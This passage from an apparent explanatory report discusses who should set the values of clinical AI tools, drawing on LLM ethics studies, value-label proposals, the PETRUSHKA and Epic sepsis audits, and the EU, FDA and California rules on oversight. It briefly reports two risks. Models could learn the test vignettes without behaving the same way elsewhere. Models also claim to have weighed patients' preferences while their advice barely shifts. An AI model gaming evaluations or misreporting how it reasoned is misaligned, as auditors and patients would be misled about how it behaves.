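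Twenty-five US physicians each answered 50 cases once. In 24 of the cases, neither choice got more than 70% of their votes. The researchers also gave each case to 12 LLMs, ten times per model. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. In a separate check on three models, repeating the same question changed 3% of the answers, rewording the cases changed fewer than 9%, and reversing their ethical content changed 23%.

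The physicians may have been as consistent as the models. Each answered a case only once, and might well have given the same answer if asked ten times. The study compares the spread of opinion among 25 people with one model's repeated answers. This difference matters for patients. If doctors split 55 to 45 on a case and 1,000 such patients each see a different doctor, about 550 will hear one recommendation and 450 the other. If all 1,000 consult the same LLM instead, nearly all will probably hear the same recommendation.

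To find out which principles lay behind the answers, Chandak and colleagues scored each choice +1 if it promoted a principle, −1 if it violated it and 0 if it did neither. They then looked for the four weights that best predicted the answers:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*<sub>A</sub>Δ<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>Δ<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>N</sub>Δ<sub>N</sub> + *w*<sub>J</sub>Δ<sub>J</sub>

Here *p* is the chance of picking the first choice, each *w* is the weight on one principle, and each Δ is the first choice's score on that principle minus the second's. A further step turns the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

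Eight of the 12 models fell within the physicians' range, which covers the 95% of individual physicians whose shares were closest to those of the physicians as a group. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8% of the weight, while the physicians as a group gave it 43.7%.

The gap in any one decision is smaller than these shares suggest. Suppose one choice promotes autonomy and violates nonmaleficence, and the other does the reverse. If the remaining weight is spread evenly over the other three principles, the formula implies that the physicians would choose autonomy about 61% of the time, while a model that gave autonomy a 10% share would choose it about 36% of the time. That is still a large difference for patients who have said what they want, as the patients or their representatives had in these cases.

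"Within the physicians' range" is a fairly easy standard to meet. Each physician's shares come from only 50 answers, so some of the variation between physicians is probably noise, which widens the range. When other physicians rescored the choices, the highest-ranked principle stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, although the order of the models by distance from the physicians was more stable. The panel was also a convenience sample, mostly from academic medical centres. Nobody asked patients, so a model could match the doctors closely and still give patients' wishes less weight than patients would. OpenAI partly funded the research, and OpenAI's own model was among the outliers. Developers may since have changed or replaced any of the 12 models.

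Chandak and colleagues worry more about everyone using the same model than about the values of any particular one. The 12 models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, but a patient usually encounters only the one her hospital or phone provides. With physicians, she can get a second opinion, and the doctors on a ward can argue with each other. Reading the model's reasons wouldn't necessarily reveal a consistent preference to her, because the models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides before giving the usual answer.

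A lot of money may also be at stake. David Cutler and colleagues found that physicians' beliefs about treatment predict regional differences in US health spending better than financial incentives or patients' preferences do. Those beliefs now vary from doctor to doctor, but a widely used model could push many decisions the same way.

Hospitals could run several models with different priorities and show the clinician where their outputs differ. But someone would have to choose the models and decide whether to give them equal weight, so the question of who sets the goal would remain.

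### Letting patients choose

A patient has the best claim to set the goal for decisions about her own treatment. Software could collect her priorities and adjust its advice to fit them, which would also reduce the risk of giving every patient the same answer.

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) ran a pilot to see whether LLMs adjust in this way. It used only two vignettes, one about a patient on chemotherapy who had no primary care and one about a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each vignette included either no stated preference or one of 12 statements, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. Four LLMs answered each version once, giving 104 answers, and rated how aggressive their own recommendation was from 1 to 5.

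When no patient preference was stated, GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3.5, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. All four models' responses acknowledged the patient's preferences every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible move of four points. In the text, Basu gives 3% to 7%, which doesn't fit his own figures. Where a preference implied more or less aggressive treatment, DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the expected direction, and Gemini's did so 62.5% of the time.

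It is hard to say whether these shifts were too small. A patient with chest discomfort may dislike tests and still need one, and nobody established how far the advice should have moved. A model that starts at 2 can become only one point more conservative. The models also produced the ratings themselves, and no clinician checked them.

Basu then tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to take more account of preferences, using only the cardiac vignette. The two best raised the share of shifts in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%, or from four out of eight to five. The pilot is too small to rank models or prompts, but it gives a good reason not to treat a model's statement that "I have considered your preferences" as evidence that the preferences changed its answer.

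Individual patients couldn't set every goal even if the software responded perfectly to them. The label used to train a sepsis model is the same for everyone on the ward, and a patient who asked for a very low threshold would take up nursing time that other patients need. Some patients are unconscious or too ill to say what they want. Others don't know yet, and their answers may depend on whether the doctor talks about the chance of surviving or the chance of dying.

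### Panels, payers and public bodies

Shared goals need a group decision. In *Alignment Plausibility*, Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) propose a "clinical constitution" for health AI, a written statement of values that developers would use in training and regulators would use in oversight. The clinical professions would help write it, drawing on their existing ethical codes, and people with lived experience of illness would contribute through organised discussions. The constitution would allow a range of defensible approaches and adapt to different cultures. Williams and colleagues are mainly concerned with mental health, where a chatbot that always reassures people may please them while making their condition worse. They also favour writing values down because clinicians, regulators and users can then object to them.

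A mixed panel can still fail to agree, even if all its members are sensible. Suppose a doctor, a patient and a ward manager each rank three aims for a sepsis tool.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Catch more cases | Fewer false alarms | Equal accuracy for all groups |
| Patient | Equal accuracy for all groups | Catch more cases | Fewer false alarms |
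| Manager | Fewer false alarms | Equal accuracy for all groups | Catch more cases |

Two of the three prefer catching more cases to having fewer false alarms, two prefer fewer false alarms to equal accuracy, and two prefer equal accuracy to catching more cases. Whichever aim they adopt, a majority would rather have a different one, so the result depends on the order in which the chair puts them to a vote. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a few modest conditions and avoid every such difficulty. Yu and colleagues cite his result as a limit on group decisions in medicine. Panels can often still reach a workable compromise by discussing how strongly they feel, but they can't claim to have discovered a single group preference.

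Payers also have a legitimate interest, because their other members bear the cost of wasteful care. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Value Alignment Is Becoming Healthcare AI's Defining Issue* reports on an event where Ashok Chennuru of the insurer Elevance Health said that the company uses AI to automate parts of its approval process but keeps human review for denials. He also described using claims and clinical data to balance cost against quality. Human review covers individual denials but doesn't settle what balance the software should aim for, and an insurer that chose the balance alone would have a conflict of interest. A payer's interest seems safer when expressed as a published budget or coverage rule, which doctors and patients can challenge, than as a hidden weight in a recommendation.

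National bodies can settle questions that would cause trouble if each hospital answered them differently. Yu and colleagues describe the equation that laboratories use to estimate kidney function from a blood test. Its developers aimed for accuracy, and until 2021 guidelines recommended adjusting the result for whether the patient was Black, because this brought estimates closer to measured kidney function. In 2020, major hospitals began to object that the adjustment could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant and treated race as biology. A task force set up by the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology then recommended a new equation without race, which balanced accuracy against fairness. Clinicians were heavily involved through these organizations, but no single doctor or hospital could have made the change for the whole country.

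National decisions are slow, though, and may not suit every place. When an audience member asked Kohane whether ethical codes for AI would have to vary by ZIP code, he said developers can and should adjust models to local laws and norms.

Wachter suggests avoiding a single built-in answer where possible. Software could give the clinician several recommendations and explain the trade-offs of each. For the man with back pain, it might describe waiting, physiotherapy and an immediate scan, with the costs and likely findings of each. This would work best for decisions that a doctor and patient have time to discuss. It would be harder to apply to a sepsis alert, which either appears or doesn't. Even when the software offers several options, somebody still has to choose which ones to list and which to put first.

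The case for clinicians setting the goal is therefore strongest for choosing the outcome and the label, where knowledge of patients and records matters most. The goal also sets how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one miss. Clinicians can explain what each kind of error leads to, but patients should have at least an equal say in how bad it is. When the goal determines who gets scarce care, clinicians are one of several interested parties.

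### Labels for the values in a model

People who use the software need to know its goal, whoever chose it. In 2026, a group led by Kohane proposed a "Values In the Model" label in *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, published in the journal *NEJM AI*. The label is meant to reveal the priorities in AI tools, such as saving costs, patient autonomy or aggressive treatment, according to *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, an announcement from the University of Minnesota, a co-author's institution. The proposal is part of a project called RAISE. The Harvard Medical School Center for Bioethics reports that the project's September 2025 conference brought together clinicians, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates and developers, and that its sponsors included Microsoft and Palantir.

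Under the labelling scheme described in *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, developers would supply part of the information, including whether they had designed the tool to favour a particular party, such as a hospital that earns more when it provides more care. Independent tests would supply the rest. A label might show that a tool tends to recommend intervention, or that it prioritises preventing harm over autonomy. It would cover decisions about individual patients as well as those that reflect an organisation's business model.

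For the tests, researchers would build a large library of vignettes in which values conflict. Clinicians, patients, insurers, ethicists, public health experts and others would judge each one, and the label would show how often the tool's answers matched those of the majority in each group. A hospital might learn, for example, that a tool's answers usually agree with those of most insurers and differ from those of most patients.

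One of the proposal's examples shows how a majority can mislead. A young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses oral supplements, and her doctors must decide whether to feed her through a tube against her will. Among the clinicians asked, 53% put preventing harm first and 47% put her autonomy first. Fourteen LLMs were also divided. Only a tool that chose the tube would match the clinicians' majority, even though they were almost evenly split. A useful label would have to show the split as well as the majority's choice.

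The tests would also go out of date. The vignettes may end up in developers' training data, so a model could learn to do well on them without behaving the same way elsewhere. The proposal therefore calls for periodic new vignettes and logs of what the tools recommend in real care.

One label per model probably wouldn't be enough. GPT-5.2 rated its advice 4 for aggressiveness in Basu's cardiac vignette and 3 in his cancer vignette. Two vignettes can't establish a real difference between specialties, but a label that gave only an average could easily hide one. A hospital can also change a model's behaviour with its own instructions, as the letters about the boy's height show, so testers would need to examine the version the hospital runs.

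The proposal leaves open who would run the system. According to Basu, its authors concluded that no existing organisation had the necessary combination of expertise in AI, medicine and ethics. A label also wouldn't settle which values a hospital should choose. A hospital board could read that a tool favours insurers more often than patients and choose it for that reason. A patient who read the same label could object, but she would still get the tool's advice unless the hospital offered her another tool or a doctor willing to disagree with this one.

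## How can a clinical team define a goal and check that the algorithm serves it?

Once a hospital has decided who should have a say in an algorithm's goal, it still has to make that goal testable. "Find sepsis early" is too vague because it doesn't specify which patients count as septic, how early is early enough, or how many false alarms the nurses can handle. A clinical team can use these steps to make the goal specific and then check the tool against it.

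| Step | Who does it | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Name the decision the tool will change | The staff who make that decision, and their manager | A prediction that nobody can act on |
| Write down the outcome that matters | Patients and clinicians | A goal that suits the vendor or the available data better than the patient |
| Compare that outcome with the label | Clinicians and a data analyst | A proxy that leaves some patients out, as spending did |
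| Agree how bad each error is | Patients, clinicians and whoever manages the staff's time | A threshold that nobody deliberately chose |
| Run the tool silently on local patients | The data analyst | Accuracy that doesn't carry over from other hospitals |
| Read cases where the label and clinical judgment differ | Clinicians who can't see the tool's score | Faults in the label that accuracy figures hide |
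| Monitor outcomes and overrides after launch | A named clinician and the analyst | Falling accuracy, growing deference and alerts that help nobody |
| Change or withdraw the tool | A committee that can switch it off | A bad tool that stays on because nobody has the job of removing it |

A team that starts by choosing a product usually inherits the vendor's outcome and label, and often its suggested threshold as well.

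### Starting with the decision

The team should be able to say who will do what differently when the score is high. On a ward where nurses already examine every patient each hour, a sepsis alert that prompts them to examine the patient may change very little. Specifying what staff will do differently also makes the outcome more precise. For example, an alert meant to bring a doctor to the bedside sooner has to appear before the doctor would have come anyway.

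AmbuFlex, a publicly funded organisation in Denmark, builds questionnaires that patients fill in at home, many of which help a clinic decide whom to contact. Schougaard, Jessen and colleagues (2026) describe in *A generic and adaptable model of developing, implementing, and maintaining patient-reported outcomes* how their organisation has introduced 90 of these systems in two Danish regions since 2011. A hospital department usually approaches AmbuFlex with a problem, and they first work out whether a questionnaire would solve it. A working group that includes clinicians, secretaries and managers agrees on the purpose. Specialists from other hospitals comment on the draft questions, and seven or eight patients test them while thinking aloud.

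Clinicians in the group then assign a colour to each possible answer. Green means the patient doesn't need attention, yellow means they may need it, and red means they do. A single red answer often makes the whole response red. In an invented example, a man with epilepsy who reports good sleep, a good mood and a fall during a seizure would get red overall.

Under this rule, clinicians will read some red responses from patients who turn out to be fine. The group accepts these false alarms because it is trying to make sure that nobody who needs attention gets a green. Many questionnaires also ask whether the patient wants contact with the clinic, in case they have a reason that the other questions don't cover.

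An AmbuFlex algorithm is a set of written rules, so a clinician who thinks an answer should be yellow instead of red can point to the rule and argue for changing it. In a model that learns from past records, the source of the same disagreement would be much harder to find. But patients have more influence over AmbuFlex's questions than over its colours, which rest mainly on clinicians' judgment. If patients should have an equal say in how bad it is to miss a problem, they ought to help choose the colours too.

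In some of these clinics, nobody contacts a patient whose response is green, so staff could easily overlook a mistake. AmbuFlex therefore links green responses to hospital records to look for critical incidents. A hospital with a sepsis model could do the same for patients with low scores. But AmbuFlex's check covers only patients who take part. Participation has ranged from 35% of patients with rheumatoid arthritis to 77% of those with inflammatory bowel disease, and vulnerable patients are less likely to join.

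### Leaving part of the goal to the patient

When a decision concerns one patient's treatment, the team can let that patient set part of the goal. PETRUSHKA, a project led from the University of Oxford, has done this for antidepressants. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) explains how its tool works.

For each drug, the tool predicts how severe the patient's depression will be after eight weeks, how likely the patient is to stop taking the drug, and how likely each of 30 side effects is. The first two predictions start from the records of 187,757 people in England who took fluoxetine. The tool then uses results from clinical trials to estimate how much better or worse the patient would do on another drug.

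The tool combines the predictions into a score from 0 to 1, with a third of the weight on symptoms, a third on staying on the drug and a third on side effects. It divides the weight for side effects according to the patient's preferences. For example, if a woman cares equally about nausea and weight gain and not about any other side effect, each gets a sixth of the total weight. Her doctor can exclude drugs that are unsuitable because of her medical history or other medicines. The tool then shows the three highest-scoring drugs, and she and her doctor choose together.

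The patient can divide up the third of the score assigned to side effects but can't change its size. Someone who would put up with almost anything to feel less depressed gets the same three-way split as someone who would rather stay slightly depressed than gain weight. Ostinelli and colleagues present the equal weights as a choice for the first version. The three parts also overlap, because people often stop taking a drug because of its side effects, so a drug that causes nausea may lose points twice. The tool doesn't predict emotional blunting, a side effect that Ostinelli and colleagues acknowledge is significant for patients.

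The project's randomised trial, published in April 2026, compared the tool with usual care at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK. After eight weeks, 17% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking their first drug, compared with 27% in the usual-care group, according to HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*. The researchers had chosen this outcome years before they had any results. In the project's protocol, *Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression*, Tomlinson, Furukawa and colleagues (2019) stated that a difference of 10 percentage points would be clinically relevant.

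Staying on a drug is a proxy for benefiting from it, and the evidence that patients felt better is weaker. Symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, the PETRUSHKA group scored about two points better on a 27-point depression scale, but only 129 patients in each group supplied a score, about half of those who entered the trial.

Patients also knew which group they were in, and patients who help choose their drug may persist with it longer, whichever drug it is. Andrea Cipriani, who led the trial, told HCPLive that it couldn't show whether the benefit came from better matching or from asking patients what they wanted. If it came from asking, doctors could get much of the benefit without an algorithm.

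The advantage appeared in primary care, where 16% of patients with the tool and 28% without it stopped their drug. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports no significant difference among patients treated by psychiatrists, and quotes a suggestion that psychiatrists' greater experience leaves less room for improvement. That may be true, but the published totals imply that this comparison included only 33 patients, far too few to test the explanation. Five of the 15 patients with the tool stopped their drug, as did 3 of the 18 without it.

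### Auditing the Epic sepsis model

Hospitals that buy a finished product can't change its goal, but they can check whether it suits their patients. Karandeep Singh's group in Michigan did this with the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. In their 2021 study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, sepsis occurred in 7% of hospital stays.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) identified sepsis using clinical criteria instead of Epic's billing codes. The criteria were based on SEP-1, the standard by which US hospitals report the quality of their sepsis care. At an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of the cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In every 1,000 hospital stays, about 70 patients would have had sepsis, of whom the model would have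 flagged 23 and missed 47. It would also have raised about 170 false alarms, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Clinicians had already noticed many of the patients whom the model caught. MedCity News (2021) reported that in 7% of cases, the model found a patient whom clinicians had missed.

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first version was a regression formula with the same fixed weights for every hospital. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection. The second version combines many small decision trees, is trained to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3 instead of by billing codes, and can adapt to a hospital's own past patients. Its inputs still include medicines the patient has received, so a hospital should check whether those include antibiotics.

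Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients in four health systems. At thresholds where each version caught 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the patients the old version flagged had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the new one.

However, that 60% leaves out some of the patients who became septic soonest. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the new model's scores during a patient's first hour if the results of a standard blood count aren't available yet, because early scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so of every 100 patients with sepsis, the model caught 60% of the other 70, or 42. A hospital that expects it to catch 60 in 100 would overestimate it, although doctors may well recognise many of the 30 excluded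 patients without help, since they are ill on arrival.

### Three definitions, one set of scores

Dutta and colleagues tested the new version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in Massachusetts, before deciding whether to use it. They trained it on about 250,000 of the group's past encounters and then ran it silently for more than five months on 198,494 new ones. They compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis.

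| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Flagged patients per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model training | 5,832 | 89% | 9 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 85% | 17 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 94% | 15 |

The last column uses thresholds that balance the share of cases caught against the share of other patients flagged. The model has its highest AUC for SEP-1, but fewer patients meet that definition, so staff would assess about 15 flagged patients for each true case instead of 9. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would miss this extra work.

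The best definition of sepsis depends on how the team will use the algorithm's alerts. Sepsis-3 includes more patients who turn out not to have an infection than the stricter Adult Sepsis Event, which requires several days of antibiotics. A team that wants nurses to look at patients sooner might accept Sepsis-3. If each alert automatically triggered antibiotics, the Adult Sepsis Event would probably be a better test, because patients without an infection would receive drugs they didn't need.

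The team also has to decide how many false alarms it will accept for each true case the model catches. At the balancing threshold for Sepsis-3, the model would have caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all encounters. Dutta and colleagues found that it had a positive net benefit only at low decision thresholds, which suit a hospital where a false alarm does little harm. A false alarm that takes a nurse ten minutes to check might do little harm on a well-staffed ward but too much on a ward with one nurse at night.

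### What silent running can show

A silent trial, in which staff don't see the scores, tests the tool on current local data without exposing anyone to its mistakes. It also keeps the alerts from influencing the sepsis diagnoses used to judge the tool. Once alerts are live, a doctor who sees one may order cultures and start antibiotics, and those orders are half of what the Sepsis-3 definition requires. If the patient's kidneys are failing for another reason, the records may show sepsis and the alert will look correct.

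Wong and colleagues could not run the new model silently, because their hospitals relied on sepsis alerts for patient care and had already switched to the new model. They acknowledge that the alerts could have made the model look more accurate. Sepsis was about as common after the switch as before, which suggests that any such effect was small.

A silent trial can also show whether the tool would give staff useful warning. At Mass General Brigham, half of the correct warnings came at least 3.4 hours before the onset of sepsis. Doctors often order a lactate blood test when they suspect sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 89% to 75%. Excluding scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order caused no such drop. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore come from patients whom a doctor was already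 worried about.

But nobody acts on a silent score, so the trial can't show whether nurses will respond to the alerts or whether patients will benefit.

### Reading the cases that don't fit

Accuracy is measured against the label, so the team has to check the label itself by reading patients' records. Two doctors could each judge whether a patient had sepsis without seeing the label or the tool's score, then discuss any case where either disagreed with the label. They might find, for example, that some patients were labeled as having sepsis because they had a routine culture and antibiotics after surgery and their organ function was poor for some other reason.

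Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 random records to confirm that their database queries and definitions worked as intended. This is a sensible check for programming errors, but only about 3% of encounters involved sepsis, so 35 random records would probably include one case or none. To test the label, a team should deliberately include patients with high scores but no sepsis label, and patients with the label but low scores.

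It should also look for the untreated patients whom the Sepsis-3 label leaves out, perhaps among unexpected deaths and emergency transfers to intensive care.

The reviewers can also be wrong. They know what happened to the patient, which makes early signs look more obvious than they were, and they may share their colleagues' blind spots. If two careful doctors often disagree, the hospital's definition of the outcome is still too vague.

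### Deciding whether to adopt the tool

Somebody then has to weigh the results and be able to reject the tool. Stanford Health Care in California uses a procedure called FURM, short for "fair, useful and reliable AI models". It combines an ethics review, a simulation of how useful the tool would be, a financial forecast, a check that the hospital's computer systems can support the tool, and plans for launching and monitoring it. The ethics review draws on the views of patients, clinicians and developers to identify conflicts between their values. Stanford's data scientists have described using FURM on six tools, the smallest of which would affect several dozen patients a year and the largest tens of thousands.

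The simulation tests whether the hospital has enough staff to act on the tool's results, which accuracy doesn't measure. In an invented example, a tool correctly identifies 40 patients a week who would benefit from a conversation about end-of-life care, but the hospital's specialists have time for only 10. Improving the tool's accuracy might help a little, but hiring another specialist would help much more.

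According to Stanford HEAL-AI's *Our Process*, a small team without great technical expertise can finish the ethics assessment within 30 days. The team reports to an executive committee, which makes the decision, and it sometimes helps the hospital say no. Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) stresses that senior executives need to sponsor and take part in this work. It covers an event where Christopher Sharp, Stanford Health Care's chief medical information officer, spoke about the procedure.

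It isn't clear how many tools go through the full assessment. Stanford Health Care's *Enhancing Patient Care With AI* tells patients that the governance group assesses every new AI tool with FURM. But Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI* quotes Nigam Shah, the hospital's chief data scientist, as saying that software for transcribing Zoom meetings wouldn't need a FURM assessment. Exempting low-risk tools is reasonable as long as the hospital later checks how staff use them. A transcription tool becomes riskier if doctors start using it to write medical notes.

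### What override records reveal and hide

After launch, records of overrides can show where a tool fits badly. If doctors on a kidney ward reject 90% of the alerts and doctors elsewhere reject 50%, chronic kidney disease may be triggering false sepsis alerts. AmbuFlex tracks whether clinicians read patients' responses and whether they decide to contact the patient. If clinicians keep deciding that a particular red answer needs no contact, the working group has good reason to consider making it yellow.

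A falling override rate is harder to interpret, because the tool may have improved or clinicians may have stopped checking its recommendations. In this invented example, the tool makes 1,000 recommendations every month, 100 of them wrong.

| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that clinicians override | 80 | 20 |
| Right recommendations that clinicians override | 20 | 5 |
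| Override rate | 10% | 2.5% |
| Wrong recommendations that clinicians follow | 20 | 80 |

A manager who saw only the override rate might consider the result a success, although four times as many wrong recommendations now reach patients. Retraining the tool on these records could make matters worse, because if the labels come from what clinicians did, the 80 wrong recommendations they followed would enter the training data as correct.

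Override records also leave out omission errors, since a nurse has nothing to override when no alert appears.

To get around this, the hospital needs some judgments that the tool hasn't influenced. For a small random sample of patients, clinicians could record their own decision before they see the recommendation. Reviewers could also examine overrides along with a random sample of cases in which clinicians agreed with the tool or no alert appeared. A few hundred cases can be enough to reveal a serious problem, though not a small change. If reviewers found 10 mistakes among 200 accepted recommendations, the true rate would probably lie between about 2% and 9%.

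### Measuring outcomes after launch

Overrides show how clinicians respond to a tool, but the team also needs to know whether patients do better. Dutta and colleagues mention only one study that suggests Epic's sepsis model may have improved outcomes. Cull and colleagues reported in 2023 that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after alerts based on the model were introduced.

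Dutta and colleagues doubt the result because the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis may record more mild cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 patients with sepsis a year and 20 die. After it introduces alerts, staff also record 50 mild cases they would have overlooked, and all 50 survive. The death rate falls from 20% to 13% without the alerts saving anyone.

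The hospital could avoid this by counting deaths among everyone admitted with a possible infection, whether or not they were later diagnosed with sepsis. Better still, it could introduce the alerts on some wards before others, in random order, and compare wards with and without alerts over the same months. A single hospital may have too few deaths to detect a modest benefit, so several would probably have to pool their results.

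### Switching a tool off

The team should agree before launch what would make it change or withdraw the tool, since people find it easier to set a strict standard before they have invested in the product. For example, it might decide to raise the alert threshold if, over two months, fewer than one in ten flagged patients has sepsis, and to switch the alerts off if they have not led to earlier treatment after a year. Someone also has to repeat the local checks after a software update or a change in how the hospital records data.

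Hospitals can be slow to replace a tool even when a better one exists. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and nearly three after Epic released the second version. The second version had performed better at every threshold in all four health systems in their study. Some hospitals may have had reasons to wait, such as needing to adapt the new model to their own patients.

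### Staff, secrecy and missing evidence

This work takes time that many hospitals don't have. AmbuFlex usually takes six to nine months to get from the first discussion to a working questionnaire. It has its own facilitators, programmers and researchers, and Stanford has a data science team. Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* acknowledges that providers who buy finished tools often have no effective way to monitor how useful they remain. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

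Small hospitals have too few patients as well as too few analysts. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had only 19 SEP-1 cases between them in more than five months. If a tool caught 12 of 19 cases, or 63%, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 41% to 81%. These hospitals would do better to share an analyst and combine their data, although combined results can hide a problem at one site.

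Commercial secrecy limits what even a well-staffed team can check. Epic gives its customers full details of how it developed the second version of its model, but outsiders can't easily examine them. At Mass General Brigham, Epic decided the model's structure and inputs, while the hospitals supplied the local data. A hospital in that position can choose the alert threshold, the wards that use the model and how staff respond to an alert, or it can decline the product. Before it signs a contract, when it has the most bargaining power, it can also ask for the label's exact definition, the list of inputs and permission to publish its own results.

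There is also little direct evidence that these procedures make patients healthier. The PETRUSHKA trial tested one tool developed through careful work with patients and clinicians, so it can't show how a tool built without that work would have performed. Schougaard and colleagues cite studies in which questionnaires like AmbuFlex's reduced the use of health services without compromising safety, but those studies too tested the questionnaires, not the way the working groups designed them. No trial appears to have compared patient outcomes between hospitals that follow a procedure such as FURM and hospitals that don't.

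The individual steps have better support than that suggests, because some of them have exposed specific faults. The Michigan audit found that a widely used model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and a hospital could have learned this from a silent trial before any nurse saw an alert. A hospital that can do only part of the procedure should probably start with the silent trial and a review of a few dozen well-chosen records.

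## What does the law ask of the overseeing clinician, and can clinicians deliver it?

Hospitals that test an algorithm on their own patients usually do so by choice. Laws on medical AI mostly address a later stage, when a professional reviews the software's output. The European Union's main rule covers how developers design software and how hospitals staff its use. The US federal rule determines which products a regulator examines, and a California law determines who may refuse to pay for a patient's care.

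### The EU's rule on human oversight

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 puts strict requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an independent assessment before it goes on sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this assessment.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, particularly when a system recommends decisions.

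Awareness is a modest standard, and a developer might try to meet it with a warning in the manual. But the physicians in Qazi's first trial had taken a 20-hour course, and flawed advice still appeared to mislead them.

Hospitals have their own duties under Article 26. They must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give those people the support they need. They must also monitor the system, tell the developer about risks and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A doctor employed by a hospital has no separate duties under these two articles. A self-employed doctor who uses a high-risk system in her own practice has the same duties as a hospital.

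None of this applies to medical devices yet. The 2024 text set a start date of 2 August 2027 for them, and EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone it to 2 August 2028.

### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software depends partly on whether clinicians can check its recommendations. A 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support from the rules for medical devices. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals such as ECGs. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline, and support a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

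The FDA explains how it applies this test in its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. Developers should describe in plain language what data the software uses, how its logic works and how well it performed in testing. For example, a tool that suggests an antibiotic might qualify if it also shows the guideline, the patient's allergies and the laboratory result behind the suggestion. Software for urgent decisions generally fails the test, because the clinician wouldn't have time to review its reasoning. The 2022 version of the guidance listed sepsis alert software as an example of a regulated device.

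The 2026 revision is more lenient in one respect. The FDA previously expected exempt software to offer more than one option. It now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

The FDA's guidance puts no duties on hospitals or clinicians. The FDA assumes that clinicians can do some of the checking it leaves undone, but it doesn't require developers to prove that they do. Chanda's dermatology assistant displayed its sources, the kind of information the FDA wants clinicians to see. Yet when physicians had the right answer and thought a source supported the assistant's wrong one, they usually gave up their own.

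*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its current approach to generative AI and avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. If neither side takes on the monitoring, more of the work will fall to clinicians.

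### California's rule on insurance denials

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, applies to insurers that use software to review requests for care. The software may not deny, delay or change care wholly or partly on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

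Insurers also have to review the software's performance periodically and let the state inspect it. The software can't base its determination solely on group data, so an insurer couldn't end a woman's rehabilitation just because similar patients usually go home after 16 days.

Software can still approve care by itself. This distinction is sensible because a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment. But the law sets no minimum time for reviewing a denial. A physician deciding 60 cases in an eight-hour day would have eight minutes for each. With 300 cases, she would have about a minute and a half, and might do little more than sign what the software had drafted.

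The American Medical Association has adopted a policy of pressing for regular audits of the software and for insurers to disclose whether a qualified physician reviewed each decision.

### Disagreeing with an AI that turns out to be right

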